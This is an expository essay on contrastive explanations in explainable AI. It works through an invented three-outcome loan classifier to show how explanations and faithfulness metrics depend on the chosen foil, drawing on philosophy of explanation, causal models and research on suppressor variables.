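# Contrastive explanations for high-risk AI decisions, and why explainability metrics depend on the foil

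## What is being explained when a model decides about a person?

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. For example, it might explain why a bank's software declined a loan application rather than approving it. The outcome that occurred (the refusal) is called the *fact*, and the alternative (approval) is called the *foil*.

Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the research field that develops algorithms to make AI outputs understandable to people. The name is fairly new, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the work back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a large explanation component. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) points out that MYCIN's users could already ask "Why didn't you do X?", a question in which X is the foil. Much of the later work has concentrated on extracting the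 causes of an output without comparing it to an alternative, and researchers have built formulas, called explainability metrics, to grade the results.

A high-risk decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a decision on credit, employment, benefits or care. European law has its own list, which classifies AI systems rather than decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. The legal text in *Annex III* covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Under the classification rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, but never if it profiles people, as credit scoring does. *The EU’s New “High-Risk AI” Rulebook* (Popescu,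 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines do not exempt a system merely because a human formally takes part. The rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updates.

### A loan model with three outcomes

A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of outcomes. Take an invented lender whose classifier has three of them: decline, referral to a human reviewer, and approval. The inputs are three features of the applicant, each equal to 1 if adverse and 0 if not: high debt (d), missed payments (m) and a short credit history (h). From these the classifier computes a number for each outcome, the *class score*, which machine-learning papers also call a logit:

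- decline = 3d + 2m + h
- referral = 1 + 3d + 0.5h
- approval = 4 − 0.5d − 0.5m − 3h

The model selects the outcome with the highest score. Three yes-or-no features have only eight possible combinations, so the model's whole behaviour fits in a small table.

| High debt | Missed payments | Short history | Decline score | Referral score | Approval score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | approval |
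| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | approval |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | referral |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | referral |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | referral |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | decline |

The applicant whose case needs explaining is in the last row. She has all three adverse features, her scores are 6, 4.5 and 0, and the model declines her.

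Class scores can take any value, so classifiers usually turn them into probabilities with the *softmax* function. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The probability of decline is e^6 / (e^6 + e^4.5 + e^0), or 403.4 / 494.4, which is about 0.816. Referral gets about 0.182 and approval about 0.002. Only the differences between the scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities. The probability of decline therefore can't be calculated from its score of 6 alone.

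A model with just two outcomes often produces a single probability, say of default, and somebody has to choose the *decision threshold*, the probability above which the lender refuses. That choice is not part of the model. If the invented lender allowed automatic refusals only above 0.9 and sent less certain ones to a reviewer, the same applicant, with the same 0.816, would be waiting for a human decision. Martens and colleagues observe that a deployed AI system may well combine several models with decision logic and business rules, so the fact to be explained sometimes depends as much on the lender's policy as on the model. The loan example has no threshold, so this kind of policy doesn't affect its outcome.

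### Explaining one output

The decision to be explained is therefore the model's refusal of this applicant. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", which is easily confused with it. If a model relies on proxies that predict default without causing it, even a perfectly accurate account of the model will teach the applicant little about her own finances. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on explanation, also separates explanation from justification. A justification argues that a decision was good, but need not describe how it was made. A lender who replies that people with such records often default has justified the refusal, but has explained it only if the model in fact works that way.

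Anyone can explain the loan model by reading its formulas. A deep neural network can't be explained this way, and many of the methods for explaining one are *post-hoc*, meaning that a second algorithm examines the model's behaviour after training and generates the explanation. This works for almost any model, but the second algorithm can be wrong about the first. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation cites the applicant's employment stability when the model does not use it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines *faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. The paper notes that faithfulness matters legally in the United States, where a creditor who declines an applicant must list the principal reasons. A toy model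 is useful here because we can check any explanation against its formulas.

Post-hoc explanations of a single output mostly take one of two forms. An *attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a model score. The formula for the applicant's decline score supplies these numbers directly, with 3 for high debt, 2 for missed payments and 1 for the short history. An *example-based explanation* is instead a case, which may be a similar past applicant, a prototype of the people the model declines, or a training example that strongly influenced the model. It may also be a *counterfactual explanation*, a changed version of the input for which the model would have given another outcome. For example, if the applicant had missed no payments, her scores would have been 4, 4.5 and 0.5, and her file would have gone to a reviewer.

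The two forms can differ greatly in how much the reader has to take in. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when a counterfactual would have shown that another $200 of income was enough for acceptance.

### Declined rather than what?

"Why was I declined?" does not state its foil. Miller writes that people often leave the foil out, and that listeners are good at inferring it from language and tone. In his example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she did not leave the door closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well.

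The declined applicant's question is also ambiguous. She may well mean to ask why the model did not approve her. A short credit history adds 1 to the decline score and subtracts 3 from the approval score, so it widens the gap between them by 4 points. High debt widens it by 3.5 and missed payments by 2.5. The short history therefore has the largest effect on the gap, although it contributed least to the decline score.

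But perhaps she never expected approval, only that a person would look at her file. High debt adds 3 to both the decline score and the referral score, so it cannot explain why decline beat referral. Her short history favours decline by only half a point. Missed payments add 2 to the decline score and nothing to the referral score, so they account for most of the difference.

Or she may be comparing herself with her neighbour, whom the model approved last week. If he has no adverse features, they differ on all three, and each could be part of the answer. Now suppose he has also missed payments but has neither high debt nor a short history. The model gives him scores of 2, 1 and 3.5 and approves him. Missed payments explained almost everything in the previous comparison, but they cannot explain why the model treated these two applicants differently, since both have them.

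*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same effect with a hiring decision. If somebody asks why a firm hired Person X rather than rejecting them, the explainer can leave out that X applied for the job, because X would also have applied if they had been rejected. If somebody asks why the firm hired X rather than Person Y, the explainer may also leave out X's relevant college degree, because Y has one too.

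Approval and referral are *outcome foils*, other outputs that the model could have given for the same applicant. The neighbour is a *reference case*, another input to compare with the one being explained. A reference case can be a real person, an invented input such as an applicant with no adverse features, or a whole distribution of inputs. Papers also call it a baseline or a background. The *margin* measures how far the fact is ahead of an outcome foil, and is the fact's class score minus the foil's. The applicant's margin is 6 against approval and 1.5 against referral.

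Researchers use the word foil in different ways. Miller, drawing on a long philosophical debate about contrast, separates "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P but Q?", where Q happened in some other situation. He calls the hypothetical Q a foil and the real one a surrogate. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025), which deals with conclusions that follow from a database of facts and rules, uses foil for a person. In its example, the database implies an interview for Alice but not for Bob, and Bob is the foil. The broader usage, which covers both hypothetical outcomes and real cases, seems better here, because changing either the outcome foil or the reference case can change the answer, and readers may assume the wrong one if an explanation leaves it unstated. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents programmed with beliefs, desires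 and intentions, advises designers to ensure the foil matches what the user expected, for instance by letting the user specify it.

### Grading the answer

A lender with many thousands of applicants cannot check every explanation by hand. An *explainability metric* is a formula that takes a model, an input and an explanation, and scores the explanation on some desirable property. The formulas for faithfulness are among the most varied. One metric deletes the features that the explanation names and measures how far the model's score for the predicted outcome drops, counting a large drop as a sign of faithfulness. Another deletes all the other features and counts a small drop as the good sign. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of metric partly determines which explanation an auditor will call faithful.

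The only model score in either metric's formula is the score for the predicted outcome, which for the declined applicant is the decline score. We can test the explanations "high debt", "missed payments" and "short history" by deletion, which in this model can mean setting the feature to 0. Deleting high debt lowers the decline score from 6 to 3, while deleting missed payments lowers it to 4 and deleting the short history lowers it to 5, so "high debt" ranks highest.

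The debt explanation would get the same score if the applicant had asked why no reviewer saw her file, but it doesn't answer that question. Setting her debt to 0 also lowers the referral score by 3, from 4.5 to 1.5, so decline still leads by the same 1.5 points. The metric's arithmetic is correct, and the model hasn't changed. But if the correct answer changes with the contrast, it is unclear what a score for "the explanation" measures.

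## Why do philosophers say that an explanation needs a contrast?

The declined applicant asked one question, but the correct answer depended on whether she was comparing her refusal with approval, with referral or with her neighbour's loan. Philosophers of science noticed in the early 1980s that the same is true of ordinary why-questions. Some concluded that every explanation involves a contrast, a view called *contrastivism*. Others hold that the contrast only indicates what the listener wants to know. If they are right, the quality of an explanation might not depend on the foil.

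The standard example is a joke about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which Alan Garfinkel used in a 1981 book on explanation in social theory. The story is apocryphal, as the Evolving Thoughts blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* points out. As Gijsbers (2018) retells it in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other establishments, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading a morally good life. The joke works because the priest's wording fits both contrasts.

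### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from the claim that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. The words "Why is this conductor warped?" do not fully specify a question until the context supplies a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The *topic* is the proposition that needs explaining, in this case that the conductor is warped. The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of reason counts as an answer. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to every part of the body.

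Van Fraassen writes a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and R is the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that every other member of X is false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the sense of R. Why-questions therefore have presuppositions, which can be false. If Peter and Paul both have a disease, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has it. Similarly, if the lender had sent the applicant's file to a reviewer instead of declining the application, "Why did you decline me?" would call for a correction rather than an explanation.

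Van Fraassen evaluates an answer A by asking how probable it is, how far it *favours* the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and whether some other answer does better or makes A irrelevant. He is less confident about this part of the theory and offers no exact formula. To judge favouring, we compare the probabilities of the topic and its rivals before and after we learn A, setting aside our knowledge that the topic is true. The topic's odds against its closest rivals matter most, so a good answer can make the topic less probable. In his schematic example, learning A lowers the topic's probability from 0.099 to 0.090 but puts it far ahead of nine rivals that had been equally probable.

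The loan model shows how this works. Suppose that the eight possible combinations of features are equally common among applicants. The model declines three of the eight, refers three and approves two. Learning one of the applicant's features changes these proportions:

| What we learn | Decline | Referral | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| high debt | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| missed payments | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
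| short history | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

High debt rules out approval but leaves decline and referral equally likely, as they were before. Missed payments rule out referral but leave some chance of approval. "High debt" is therefore the better answer if the contrast class is decline and approval, and "missed payments" is better if it is decline and referral. If the class includes all three outcomes, "missed payments" is again the better answer, because it leaves decline ahead of its closest rival by three to one. This calculation counts outcomes and ignores how close they were, so the short history does exactly as well as high debt here, even though it has a larger effect on the margin against approval.

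### Lipton's Difference Condition

In his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton proposes a rule called the Difference Condition. According to the passage that Miller (2018) quotes, a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" names something that helped cause P, where no corresponding event occurred in the history of not-Q.

Lipton's favourite example, paresis, illustrates what "not-Q" means. Paresis is a late complication of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and most of them never do. In the example, Jones has paresis and Smith does not. P is Jones developing paresis, Q is Smith developing it, and the history of not-Q is Smith's actual medical history. Jones's untreated syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis if Smith never had syphilis, but not if Smith had untreated syphilis too.

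Syphilis seems not to explain why Jones fell ill rather than staying well, because most people with the same infection stay well and citing it leaves open why he did not. This verdict is less secure than the one about Smith. Without syphilis Jones would certainly have escaped paresis, so in one clear sense the infection did make the difference. Elliott Sober nevertheless gives a reason to accept the verdict. On his view, a hypothesis cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. The infection then gives illness a probability of 0.1 and health 0.9, so it fails Sober's test. It does better by van Fraassen's more lenient standard, because it shifts the odds towards illness. Philosophers can therefore disagree about whether an answer is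 good enough even when the foil is named.

The two questions about Jones also involve different kinds of contrast. He cannot both fall ill and stay well, so this contrast is *incompatible*. He and Smith could both have fallen ill, so the contrast between them is *compatible*. In the loan case, an outcome foil always gives an incompatible contrast, because the model selects only one outcome per applicant. Comparing the applicant with her approved neighbour gives a compatible contrast, because the model could have declined both.

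According to Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, when we ask why Jones fell ill, we are really asking how his past would have differed if he had stayed well, and that question is hopelessly vague because there are many ways to avoid a disease. Naming Smith as the contrast makes it manageable. We imagine Jones well while holding his past fixed wherever it resembles Smith's, including in respects that nobody has checked. Lipton compares this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment, in which a researcher looks for the one relevant difference between two otherwise similar cases.

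In the loan example, the neighbour plays the same role as Smith. Suppose he shares the applicant's missed payments but not her high debt or short history. The explanation must then lie in those two differences. Even with the missed payments, the model would approve her if she had neither high debt nor a short history, but removing only one would leave her declined. The Difference Condition therefore narrows the explanation to these two features without determining which to cite. Lipton lists cases with several differences among the problems he leaves open.

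Lipton also admits that he has no general definition of a "corresponding" event, although his argument against David Lewis's rival account relies on the notion. Lewis proposed that we explain why E happened rather than F by citing a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F. For example, the invitation from Monash University explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. His wish to see friends doesn't explain it, because he had friends in both places and the wish would also have helped cause a trip to Oxford. Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation still could not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test, but it no longer explains his choice. The Difference Condition gives the right result if the two invitations correspond. The lack of a general definition matters less with tabular data, because the event that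 corresponds to one applicant's missed payments is the entry in the same column for another applicant.

### From philosophy to psychology and AI

The social psychologist Denis Hilton made the contrast a claim about how people explain events. In a passage that Miller's survey of the social sciences quotes, Hilton holds that people explain why something puzzling happened in this case and not in some contrasting case, rather than explaining the event as such. In this version, the foil is usually what the questioner expected to happen, because we ask why when something surprises us. An explanation is also part of a conversation, so a good explainer considers what the other person already believes.

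This helps explain an example from Cheng and Novick (1991). Investigators of a plane crash do not blame gravity, although the plane could not have fallen without it. Gravity acts just as strongly on planes that land safely, so it cannot explain why this one crashed and others did not. It is an *enabling condition*, and people reserve the word "cause" for something like a broken component or pilot error. Psychologists have proposed different accounts of how people make this distinction. Cheng and Novick tested theirs against variants of two others, one based on what is normal and the other on conversation.

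Miller's survey of more than 250 publications brought this work to the attention of AI researchers. Miller complained that most people who built explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation was. The first of his four main findings was that explanations are contrastive. He then warned against confusing counterfactuals with foils. When we test whether something was a cause, the counterfactual is a situation in which the cause is absent, while a foil is an outcome other than the one that occurred. A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal involves both, since it changes the input to reach the foil.

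The survey also explains why an unspoken foil is hard to identify. Negating "Elizabeth opened the door" does not single one out, because the negation covers every way in which she might not have opened it. Lipton thought that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, and Miller suggests that this may help listeners narrow down the possibilities.

Once the foil is known, the answer can be much shorter. Miller imagines software that identifies arthropods in images. If somebody asks why it labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, it can cite just the six legs. Six legs are not enough to make something a beetle, so a full explanation would also have to mention the eyes and wings. The explainer doesn't need to know all the causes either, a point Miller takes from Lipton and repeats in *Contrastive Explanation*. That paper also defines contrastive explanations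 formally using structural causal models, which are systems of equations that describe what depends on what.

Leaving out shared causes can hide information the applicant wants, as the comparison with the neighbour shows. The contrastive answer omits the missed payments that he and the applicant have in common, although without them her file would have gone to a reviewer. If she wanted to know why a human didn't decide her case, the answer, though entirely true, would not help her find out.

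### Does "rather than" add anything?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" means the same as "Why P and not Q?" If he is right, explanations don't need contrasts. When P and Q exclude each other, P already implies not-Q, so the question reduces to "Why P?"

Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* tests this on the 2016 American election. Donald Trump won a majority of the electoral votes, which explains why he became president and also why Hillary Clinton did not. That explanation would hardly satisfy someone who asked why Trump rather than Clinton became president, because that person wants to know why he won the majority. The loan model illustrates the same problem with numbers. Decline excludes both approval and referral, so on Temple's analysis "Why decline rather than approve?" and "Why decline rather than refer?" both reduce to "Why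 decline?" and should have the same answer. But the short history contributes most to the margin against approval, while missed payments contribute most to the margin against referral.

Gijsbers also discusses Lipton's argument that one can explain a contrast without explaining the plain fact. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* while another theatre was showing *Candide*. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, since it does not explain why he went out at all. John Carroll, who shared Temple's view, replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the example of a man who repeatedly stabs his own hand with a knife and says that putting it in a fire would hurt more. This explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself. It is hard to see how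 Carroll could hold that a preference explains the plain fact in Lipton's case but not in this one.

David-Hillel Ruben tried a different reduction, which requires that P prevented Q. This works for an election, where one candidate's victory prevents the other's, but not for paresis, because Jones's illness didn't prevent Smith from getting it too.

Christopher Hitchcock's proposal is the most successful. He says that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P *given that either P or Q happened*. A factor is relevant if it changes the probability of P under that assumption. We can check this against the table of proportions. Given that the outcome was decline or referral, the probability of decline is 1/2. Adding high debt leaves it at 1/2, so debt is irrelevant, but adding missed payments raises it to 1. Given that the outcome was decline or approval, the probability of decline is 3/5.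 Adding high debt raises it to 1, while adding missed payments raises it only to 3/4.

Hitchcock thus reaches the answers the contrastivist wanted, using a question that looks non-contrastive. Shan doubts that he has removed the contrast, since a contrastivist could accept the analysis and point out that Q is still in the assumption. The dispute makes little difference to someone grading explanations, because either way they need to know the assumption to tell whether debt is relevant.

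### Questions without a foil

Paul Humphreys, and later Paul Markwick, objected that people sometimes ask why without any contrast in mind. A chemist may wonder why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it burned green rather than red. A contrastivist can reply that she is contrasting green with all other colours. If she insists that she only wants to know why there is a green flame here, the contrastivist can still say that she means "rather than there not being one". Ruben dismissed this addition as a tedious pleonasm, and Gijsbers agrees that it achieves little, since "either there is a green flame or there isn't" is true whatever happens and so excludes nothing.

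He then argues that a complete answer to her question would have to cover every way the green flame might have failed to appear, and so the flame's entire causal history. Nobody ever gives such an answer. If a colleague falls past your office window, you may learn that he jumped, that he was suicidal and that he distrusted doctors, but there would always be more to say. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation that we never have, and that the two camps mostly disagree about whether to call the fragments or the whole an "explanation".

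Petri Ylikoski defends a more modest contrastivism, which Shan also describes. He claims that we *can* analyse everything we explain as a contrast, and that doing so is fruitful. His claim is about what the chemist's answer explains, so she doesn't need to have a foil in mind. An answer that mentions only the copper explains why the flame is green rather than yellow, but not why anyone lit it.

The loan model is unusual because we can explain its behaviour completely. Its three formulas explain the refusal against every possible foil, though they do not explain why the lender adopted them. An auditor with no particular contrast in mind could reasonably ask for all three formulas. For a large neural network, a complete explanation would be a list of numbers that no applicant could use, so somebody has to select part of it, and the foil is one way to decide which part.

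### If the contrast is only pragmatic

Perhaps the contrast is part of the conversation rather than the explanation. On this view, Sutton did explain why he robs banks. The priest's question had one meaning but many correct answers, and Sutton chose one that the priest did not want. Gijsbers mentions this reading and thinks that the same issues arise under it.

Van Fraassen's own theory is pragmatic in a stronger sense, since it lets the context settle even what counts as relevant. In a chapter, Philip Kitcher and his co-author argue that without further constraints this becomes an "anything goes" theory. A lender and an applicant who both believe in astrology could make her star sign a relevant reason for the refusal. Kitcher and his co-author add that van Fraassen could avoid this only by granting that theories have some objective virtue beyond fitting the observable facts, which he would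 not accept. The objection has less force against explanations of a classifier. The loan model does not use star signs, whatever the lender and applicant believe, and its formulas show how much each feature adds to each score. The questioner's interests affect only which of these facts answer her question.

Even if only this weaker claim is true, and "Why was I declined?" has one full explanation that is the same for everybody who asks, the lender will give the applicant only part of it. Whether that part is a good answer depends on what she wanted to know. For example, "Because of your high debt" is true of the model whatever she asks, but it answers only some of her questions.

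## What does the interventionist account require of an explanation?

"Because of your high debt" answers the applicant's question only if the debt made a difference to the outcome she is asking about. The philosopher James Woodward built his *interventionist* account of explanation on this idea of making a difference. It requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have changed if something had changed its causes.

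Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, begins with a textbook calculation of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The field is proportional to the charge per unit of length and inversely proportional to the distance from the wire. This formula lets us predict the observed field, but also work out what the field would have been with twice the charge or at half the distance, and that it would have been the same for a copper wire as for an iron one. Woodward calls these *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*, and he holds that answering a range of them is both necessary and sufficient for an explanation. An explanation therefore doesn't need a law of nature. An equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives can explain the height, even if we don't want to call the equation a law.

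### Interventions and invariance

Some what-if answers explain nothing. A barometer reading drops before a storm, so it seems natural to say that if the reading had not dropped, there would have been no storm. But falling atmospheric pressure causes both, and moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather. Woodward therefore considers only changes of a special kind. An *intervention* on X, made to find out whether X causes Y, has to meet three conditions:

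- The change in X is due entirely to the intervention.
- The intervention affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all.
- The intervention does not correlate with other causes of Y.

Giving patients a pill can violate the second condition, because the act of treatment may help them recover even if the drug does nothing. Somebody who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer violates the third. A natural process can count as an intervention, so the theory does not depend on what humans can manipulate. Its definition of an intervention uses causal language, and Woodward accepts that he cannot reduce causation to anything simpler. He denies that this makes the account viciously circular, because we can check how somebody changed X without already knowing whether X causes Y.

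A relation is *invariant* if it continues to hold under some range of interventions. Woodward gives "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" as an example of a relation that is not invariant. It may be true, and it would stay true if the weather changed, but putting a penny in the pocket would not turn the penny into a dime. A relation can also be invariant under some interventions and not others. The equation for the plant holds for modest changes in water and fertiliser, but fails if somebody heats the plant to 1000°C. The formulas of the loan model hold for all eight possible inputs, until the lender replaces the model.

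Woodward's paper deals only with general facts, such as regularities and averages. He set aside single events because they raise well-known difficulties, including cases where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. The applicant's refusal is such a case, because removing only her high debt or only her short history would not change the decision, but removing both would.

### A contrast on each side

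An intervention changes X from one value to another, so a causal claim always involves at least two values of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry that Woodward also wrote, defines the causal effect on Y of X being x rather than x′ as a difference:

effect = Y(do X = x, in B) − Y(do X = x′, in B)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation "do" means that an intervention sets X to that value. B stands for the background circumstances, which often affect what the intervention changes. Changing the declined applicant's missed payments from 1 to 0 turns the refusal into a referral. The same change doesn't alter the decision for somebody with no other adverse feature, because the model approves them either way.

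The account therefore builds a contrast into both the cause and the effect. Y takes one value rather than another because X is x rather than x′. The value x′ belongs to a reference case, and the other value of Y is an outcome foil. In the loan model, x′ can go unstated because each feature has only two values. If the lender recorded debt in euros, "because you owe €20,000" would be incomplete until we knew whether the alternative was owing €15,000 or nothing.

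### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a system of equations that makes such claims precise. It contains *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the system, and *endogenous* variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables. To intervene on an endogenous variable, we replace its equation with a constant and keep the other equations. In a model of the weather, air pressure determines both the barometer reading and the storm. If we replace the barometer's equation with "low", the storm's equation stays the same, so setting the reading should not raise our estimate of the chance of a storm, although observing a low reading should.

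The loan classifier fits this format. Its endogenous variables are the three features and the outcome, and the equation for the outcome is the table of eight rows. The applicant's circumstances, which are exogenous, fix the features. Miller points out that such a model can describe an algorithm that has learned only correlations. For example, a spider's eight legs do not make it a spider, since its genes determine both, but the legs do cause classification software to label it one.

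Joseph Halpern and Pearl used structural models to define the causes of single events. In the version that Miller adopts, a set of feature values is an *actual cause* of the refusal under these conditions:

1. The applicant has those values, and the model declined her.
2. With some other values for those features, the model would not have declined her, while we hold any other variables we choose at their actual values.
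3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Missed payments are an actual cause by themselves, because without them the model would have referred her. High debt and a short history together form another actual cause, and each of the two is a *partial cause*. This deals with the difficulty that Woodward set aside. The result depends on which variables the causal model contains. If the class scores were variables too, we could set debt to 0 while holding the referral score at 4.5. The decline score would fall to 3, so the AI model would refer her, and high debt would be an actual cause on its own.

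### Miller's two questions

Miller distinguishes two types of contrastive question and extends this definition to both. "Why did the model decline me rather than refer me to a reviewer?" is a *counterfactual question*, which concerns one case and an outcome that did not happen. "Why did the model decline me but approve my neighbour?" is a *bi-factual question*, which compares two actual cases.

The answer to either kind of question is two sets of values for the same feature or features. For a counterfactual question, the actual values must be a partial cause of the fact, and the foil must be false. The alternative values must be a partial cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation. The two sets must have no value in common, which is Miller's formal version of Lipton's Difference Condition. The set of features must be as large as these requirements allow.

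The definition gives one answer to "Why decline rather than refer?", which is that the applicant has missed payments rather than none. High debt is a partial cause of the refusal, but it is not part of this answer because its absence never causes a referral. The only applicants without high debt whom the model refers are those whose sole adverse feature is a short history, and it would refer them even if they had high debt.

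The question "Why decline rather than approve?" has two answers: high debt rather than none, and a short history rather than a long one. Missed payments widen the margin against approval by 2.5 points, but they are not an answer because the model approves people without high debt or a short history whether or not they have missed payments. Miller proves that making all the changes in the answers together would produce the foil. Here, removing both the debt and the short history leads to approval, while removing only the missed payments leads to referral.

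A bi-factual question compares the applicant's case with a second real case, here her neighbour's, so nobody needs to imagine one. The actual values must be a partial cause of the outcome in her case, and the alternative values must be a partial cause of the outcome in his. If he has also missed payments but has neither of the other problems, the answers are again high debt and the short history. They stay the same even if he has no adverse features. He and the applicant then differ on missed payments too, but his clean payment record did not cause his approval. The definition therefore rules out that difference, but it gives no reason to prefer either of the other two.

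Bi-factual questions can also be about two versions of a model, as when an applicant asks why the lender's new software declined her after the old software had approved her. Others are about why two very different people received the same decision. In 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed this type of question. He found some demand for it in a study by Wang and colleagues, in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

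Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what the listener already believes, and Miller keeps this requirement, so a cause alone is not enough for an explanation. If the applicant knows about her debt but doesn't know that the lender considers her credit history short, she would learn something new only from hearing about the history.

### Changing the file or changing the applicant

Woodward's conditions, which are difficult to meet in a medical trial, are easy to meet inside a computer. An auditor can change the debt field in the applicant's file from 1 to 0 and run the model again. Nothing else in the file changes, so any difference in the output is due to that field. (The altered file may describe a very unlikely person, but that is a separate problem.) The new scores are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the model still declines her.

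Actually paying off the debt is a different intervention. Suppose paying it off would also give her the repayment record she lacks. In a structural model of her finances, the short history then depends partly on the debt, so clearing the debt changes both features to 0. The scores become 2, 1 and 3.5, and the model approves her. The statement "Removing your debt would not have changed the decision" is therefore true of the model's input, but it would be bad advice.

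A change that improves a model's estimate of repayment may not make the applicant more likely to repay. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss a bank whose explanation recommends that an applicant increase her salary. People typically assume that this would improve the real probability of repayment as well as the model's estimate. But models also use symptoms of an applicant's underlying ability to repay, and changing a symptom need not change that ability. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that recommending actions in general requires perfect knowledge of the structural model behind the data. Such knowledge is rarely available, and observational data alone cannot identify the model.

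### A feature that matters only to the model

An explanation can also mislead us about the world by giving weight to a *suppressor variable*, a feature that has no statistical relation to the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need to adjust the reading for the patient's age.

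The simplest of their examples has two features, with X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the outcome to predict and X₂ is independent of it. To see how it works, imagine a second lender whose loan officers rate applicants. Reliability is 1 for applicants who will repay and −1 for those who will default. Strict officers have a strictness of 3 and lenient ones −3, and the rating equals reliability minus strictness. The lender assigns applicants to officers at random. A model that adds strictness back to the rating predicts perfectly:

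| Officer's strictness | Rating | Model output | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 | repays |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | defaults |
| −3 | 4 | 1 | repays |
| −3 | 2 | −1 | defaults |

In a linear model like this one, a natural attribution for each feature is its weight multiplied by its value. Both weights are 1, so for the applicant in the top row the rating contributes −2 and the officer's strictness contributes 3. Strictness has the larger attribution and is the only feature in her favour. But half of the applicants repay whether their officer is strict or lenient, so strictness does not predict whether a person will repay.

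The two kinds of intervention give different results here too. If an auditor changes only the strictness field from 3 to −3, the output falls from 1 to −5. If the lender had assigned the same applicant to a lenient officer, her rating would have been 4 instead of −2, and the output would still have been 1.

A deletion test would not expose the problem. With strictness set to 0 in every file, the model classifies only two of the four cases correctly, so strictness appears important under the test. Haufe and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness metrics in general. They also report that many popular methods, including counterfactual explanations and the attribution algorithms LIME and SHAP, assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes scenarios in which a suppressor's weight is more than twice that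 of the informative feature.

These are constructed examples, and nobody knows how often the problem is serious. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concedes that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications. It also explains that a model benefits from a suppressor because the feature, though independent of the outcome on its own, becomes informative once we know the other feature. For instance, among applicants with a rating near zero, those with strict officers are the ones who repay.

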